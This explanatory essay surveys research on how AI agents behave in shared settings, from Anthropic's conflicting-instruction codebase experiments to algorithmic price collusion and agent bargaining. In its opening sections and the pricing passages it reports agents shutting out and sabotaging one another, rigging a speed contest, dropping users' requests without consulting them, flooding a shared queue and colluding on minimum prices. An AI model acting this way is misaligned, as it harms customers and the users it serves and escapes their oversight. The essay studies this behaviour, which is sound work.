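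Anthropic classified an episode as settled by force if one agent won by shutting the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unsettled when time ran out.

Agents that end an episode in a truce may have behaved badly earlier in it. In some episodes, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents shut the other agents out before they reversed this and negotiated. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

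In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. As with the concert-goers, the conflict was now over which rule to use. The losing agents also gave up on what their users had asked for because of a contest the agents had arranged themselves, when the users might have preferred to be consulted.

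Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider the other agents' goals. Contradictory instructions started the conflict, but every model faced the same situation, so the instructions can't explain why some models ended the conflict much more often than others. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, though the models also differ in many other ways. General ability doesn't seem to be enough to prevent escalation, because the more capable Mythos models were often quick to use force before they made peace.

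### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model and receive similar instructions often act alike, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. When agents act this similarly, one agent's mistake can become a failure of the whole group.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could communicate, Anthropic saw them all settle on the same strategy and defect at the same time, which sharply reduced their payoffs. Anthropic gives no figures for this experiment, so it is hard to tell how often it happened or how much the agents lost.

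In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. An agent that checks for a free place more often than the others has a better chance of getting one. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that checked 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The agents' similarity explains why so many of them flooded the queue at once, but not why they chose to flood it. If every copy had waited its turn, the queue would probably have worked well. The agents had the same incentive to flood it that people have to overfish a shared lake.

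Similar agents can also cooperate easily, including at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each agent to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

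Anthropic reports that agents colluded even without a direct communication channel, by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public list. Identical prices don't prove collusion, because strong competition can also push all sellers to the same price, close to cost. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above cost the prices stayed, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. Testing mixed groups would be a good way to learn how much similarity matters. The energy experiment didn't include any, and the mixed groups that Curvo and colleagues tested in GovSim were small and played only a few runs.

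### From assigned goals to deployment

The wording of a task can change how models behave even when the payoffs stay the same. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where agents had to take out the rubbish, but kept the mathematics the same. Of the eight models that had failed in the fishery and also played this version, five kept the house habitable for 12 months in every run. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. The models may have picked up this habit from human writing about housework.

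This makes it risky to apply a result from one simulation to a real system, even if the incentives look the same. Researchers also choose the agents' goals, how much access they have, and whether they can talk or ask a person for help. The codebase experiment, which Anthropic based on behaviour it had seen in real use, is good evidence that current models can sabotage one another when their instructions conflict, and that some models are much better than others at stopping. But the share of episodes that ended by force does not show how often such fights happen in real companies, because a server's owner would not usually give three agents conflicting instructions and leave them unsupervised for four hours.

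In deployment, users choose their agents' goals and may change them after seeing how well other people's agents do. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three repeated games, instructing them to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models then turned their strategies into code, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256 agents without calling a model at every move.

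The same instruction had different effects on different models. In a public goods game, groups using only GPT's selfish strategies did almost as badly as possible, while groups using only Gemini's still did well. But in a game about a shared resource, large groups using Gemini's strategies did poorly even when every strategy was supposed to be public-spirited.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of anyone whose agent earned more. They measured the group's total payoff on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best). When agents played in groups of four, the payoff ended up at 65% in the public goods game and 91% in the resource game. In groups of 64, it ended up at 4% and 15%, and more than 80% of users had chosen selfish instructions.

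Small groups did better partly because some of them happened to contain only public-spirited agents, which earned enough that other users copied them. Large groups hardly ever contain only such agents. A third game, in which a group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute, gave a similar but weaker result, with 57% in small groups and 23% in large ones.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The simulated users cared only about payoffs and could switch models for free, and their agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate. Real users might stay with a familiar product or object to an agent that treats others badly. Even so, the simulation shows a risk that tests with fixed goals would miss. A model may cooperate reliably when its user asks it to, but users will have a reason to stop asking if selfish agents earn more.

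## Evidence from markets and other deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from games that researchers designed. Researchers can check it against real markets by studying prices, because many firms already let software set them and some governments make every price public. Economists have also trained simulated sellers in much the same way as the agents in the orchard, so the real prices can be compared with simulated ones.

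### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two Q-learners as sellers. Their products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers competed only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

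In each period, both sellers chose one of 15 prices after seeing the two prices from the previous period. That gives 225 possible states, and each seller estimated the value of all 15 prices in every state. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers began by choosing at random and explored less as training went on.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

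where π is a seller's average profit after training, πᴺ its profit in the one-shot equilibrium, and πᴹ its profit under monopoly prices. In this market πᴺ is about 0.223 per period and πᴹ about 0.338, so a seller that earns 0.32 has a profit gain of about 85%.

Across 10,000 combinations of settings for how fast the sellers learned and how long they explored, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

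Most economists call high prices collusion only when sellers sustain them by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Otherwise, the sellers may have failed to discover that cutting prices would be profitable. To tell the two apart, Calvano and colleagues waited until training had finished, forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, and observed how the other responded.

When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that made the forced cut earned lower discounted profits than if it had kept its price high, typically by 3% to 4%.

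Two further experiments support the idea that the sellers had learned to retaliate. When the discount factor was only 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, barely more than the 12% that could arise just from rounding the equilibrium price up to the nearest available one. Sellers that couldn't remember past prices also priced almost competitively. The sellers never learned grim trigger, which is to be expected because they could set it off by accident while exploring.

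### Retaliation or a return to habit?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and saw the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The other seller cut its price in 960 of the pairs, even though a rival's price rise benefits it.

Their explanation is mechanical, because once both policies are fixed, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies, all 225 starting states eventually led to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, so the sellers would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had also noticed that from any starting point, prices tend to fall and then climb back, but interpreted the fall as punishment.

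A more decisive test is whether a seller can profit by cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut loses money in 92% of pairs, but a seller doesn't have to return to its old policy after one period. They calculated that the best possible plan against each rival, with the rival's policy held fixed, raised a seller's discounted profits by 17.5% on average. The best plan still gained 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done.

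This undermines the conclusion by Calvano and colleagues that about half of their pairs were in a Nash equilibrium and that there was very little scope for exploiting the trained sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation checked only single price changes, after which the seller resumed its usual policy. If they are right, a competitor that could study one of these sellers might exploit it, as small language models exploited larger frozen ones.

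The sellers also did badly with rivals they had not trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen sellers from different training runs and measured their prices on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level). The figure fell from 0.67 with a training partner to 0.13 with a seller from another run. In another test, the rival played grim trigger, meaning it cooperated until it was undercut and then never cooperated again. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.

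Customers pay too much under either explanation, but an authority's options depend on which one is correct. If the high prices depend on a particular pair of frozen programs, replacing one should lower prices, at least until the new pair learns to coordinate.

### How long the learning takes

With moderate exploration, Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if each period lasts an hour. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue that Q-learners learn collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. They also object that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm.

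Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their sellers began to raise prices long before their behavior settled, and a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. But software trained in advance then faces rivals it did not train with. When they paired trained sellers with new rivals and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. That recovery still takes tens of thousands of periods, or a few years if prices are set hourly.

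Soft actor-critic, a newer and faster learning method, trains neural networks, so it can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), sellers using this method could reach stable high prices within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years at one price per hour. In 36% of tests, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from cutting was typically only hundredths of a percent.

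This largely rebuts the claim that collusion must take a century to learn. But the simulation kept costs, demand and competitors the same for six years, which is a long time for them not to change. Frick's test also covers only one-period price cuts, so a longer plan might be more profitable, as it was against the Q-learners.

The other main objection, which *Learning to Charge More* (2025) credits to Abada and Lambin, is that the high prices result from imperfect exploration rather than clever algorithms. *Learning to Charge More* also derives conditions under which Q-learners get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that Q-learners with enough exploration didn't collude.

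Calvano and colleagues, however, found that profits tended to be higher when sellers explored more. The two findings are compatible because exploration in these experiments always faded over time. A seller may need to explore a lot to learn how its rival responds, and high prices may still depend on both sellers eventually stopping. If so, a firm that kept testing new prices would be less likely to collude.

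Some programs can also produce high prices without any retaliation. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this for software that estimates demand and then picks the best price. Calvano and colleagues describe how the demand estimate can go wrong. Suppose a seller loses 30% of its customers when it alone raises its price, but only 5% when its rival does too. If the two prices often rise together and the software leaves out the rival's price, it will underestimate how much customers care about price and charge too much.

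It is also unclear how much this applies to real firms, since the survey found little evidence that they use Q-learning to set prices.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in essentially the same market as Calvano and colleagues' sellers. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, read its own earlier notes, and set a price. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't tell them that the competitor was a computer program.

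Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different pricing strategies. In the first, they also warned it against actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales.

Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets of instructions. With the first set, they were substantially higher, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with the first set made the same point as the reminder about selling more when Fish and colleagues asked them, so new information in the reminder doesn't explain the difference. When two agents with different instructions competed, the one with the second set charged less and earned more.

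It is hard to predict which wording will lower prices. Fish and colleagues added a sentence to the second prompt telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory, less patient sellers should find it harder to keep prices high, but the average price was 1.69 with or without the sentence. With the sentence, the agents' notes were more likely to mention price wars.

More recent models can set high prices too. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The model's average price was 1.79, and its average profit gain was about 43% by Calvano and colleagues' measure.

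To test whether the GPT-4 agents punished price cuts, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. With the first instructions, a 10-cent lower price from a rival was associated with the agent's price being about 1 cent lower in the next period. With the second, the agent's price was only about 0.2 cents lower. Agents with the first instructions also changed their own prices more slowly, so their reactions lasted longer.

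This is much weaker evidence of punishment than a forced price cut would provide. The responses were small, and a seller that simply follows its rival's price would produce the same pattern. No large cut occurred, so Fish and colleagues didn't observe how the agents would respond to one.

Their evidence about why the agents chose their prices is stronger. They returned to early points in the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 4% of the monopoly markup. With a sentence about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038. Both tests erased the agent's other notes, so the opposite results suggest that the content of the sentences mattered.

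A shopkeeper who wanted to stay within the law might first ask GPT-4 whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 this, it said it wouldn't. The agents in Anthropic's simulated pricing game agreed on minimum prices in a private channel, but the GPT-4 agents would leave no messages to show that this answer was wrong.

### Rules that carry sanctions

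Telling a firm's agent not to collude may not be enough to prevent collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce and the total amount determines the price. The two sellers were language models trading several goods, so they could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on different goods.

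The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each, using six combinations of models. In the first, the agents had only the market's ordinary incentives. In the second, they also had written rules against collusion. In the third, a public document listed the possible violations, the sanctions, and how an offender could return to good standing. One program checked the market results for signs of coordination, and another applied the listed sanctions and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the quantities the agents chose.

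Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs (45) without rules and 5.6% (5) with sanctions. The average collusion rating fell from 3.1 to 1.8. Written rules alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

These large effects fit the theory that a rule changes a selfish agent's behaviour when breaking it is penalised. But both the sanctions and the main measures of collusion depend on visible market results, and agents might learn to keep prices high without producing the patterns that trigger a sanction. A real authority would also need access to the market data and the power to fine the firms.

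### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which have to report their prices to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the data to estimate how the software affected stations' margins (price minus costs).

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so they had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers, describe the method. For each station, they looked for sudden changes in four things:

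- how many times a day it changed its price
- how fast it responded to rivals' price changes
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software became available.

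A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might buy the software when its margins were about to rise anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology regardless of conditions at any one station. The method would fail if brands that promoted the software changed something else about their pricing at the same time.

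Clark and Ershov report that adopting the software raised stations' margins by about 15% on average. Stations without local competitors saw no such increase, which suggests that the software changed how stations competed, not just how well they predicted demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. When all had, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had, though Frick puts the increase at almost a third.

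Margins rose gradually over a couple of years, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. After all the stations in a market had adopted the programs, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but its response to a rival's price rises didn't change. The simulated Q-learners, by contrast, cut their prices after both cuts and rises.

The faster response may come partly from how the researchers identified adopters, since response speed was one of the four signs they used. That wouldn't explain why the stations responded faster only to price cuts.

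### Learned collusion, shared software and price following

The data from petrol stations are good evidence that pricing software raised margins where all competitors used it. Assad and colleagues could not determine how, because they saw the prices but not the programs, and at least three explanations fit the data.

The German stations' pricing programs may have learned separately to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues believe their sellers did. Or competing stations may have used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a product from one developer, a2i Systems. A program that receives data from several competitors and advises all of them can coordinate their prices directly, without having to learn how each will react to the others.

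The third explanation is ordinary price following. In the earlier example with two sellers, undercutting a rival is profitable only if the rival doesn't match the new price. A firm could write a price-matching rule in one line of code, and the rule would discourage price cuts even though no program had learned anything. Software makes matching easier because it can detect and match a new price within minutes.

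As Clark and Ershov explain, competition law covers firms that agree to fix prices and use software to do it. In most countries, however, a firm that independently adopts pricing software doesn't break the law if the programs then learn to keep prices high. Courts usually look for communication between competitors, and these programs can keep prices high without it.

The American lawsuits that Clark and Ershov describe mostly concern shared software. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 cases against RealPage, which makes pricing software for apartment buildings, claiming that landlords used it to coordinate on higher prices. A similar case in January 2023 accused hotel operators in Las Vegas of coordinating through a program called Rainmaker. These were allegations rather than findings, and even if true, they would show that competitors can coordinate through a common supplier,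 not that separate programs had learned to collude.

In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, called for more monitoring and evidence before any change in the law. It suggested that if the evidence pointed to more collusion, firms accused of anticompetitive behaviour might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed, and the law might also cover the companies that supply the software.

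Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software that petrol stations use, which would at least separate shared programs from independent ones. They also suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that retaliate against price cuts. Calvano and colleagues propose something similar, and point out that no one could test human managers this way.

Such tests would need more than a forced price cut, because a program that just drifts back to its usual price could fail the test as easily as one that punishes its rival. An authority could also force a price rise, pair the program with unfamiliar competitors, and calculate the most profitable way to undercut it.

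### Agents that bargain for people

Pricing software usually acts for firms, but agents can also trade for individuals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment (2026), Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy or sell, and at what price. The agents then found partners and bargained without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

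Anthropic ran this mixed-motive market four times to test whether a better model gets a better price, and told participants only afterwards which run was real. In two runs, including the real one, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold the same item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

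In this market, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices requested by people who gave that instruction.

The people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

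With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out that some of them could tell the difference. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. Strangers bargaining over larger sums might check their results more carefully, or lose more.

People who can't tell how well their agents are doing may also be slow to replace them. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, selfish agents spread because users saw who earned more and copied the higher earners. The employees in *Project Deal* saw the results of all four runs side by side, which a real customer never would, and many still didn't prefer the stronger agent.
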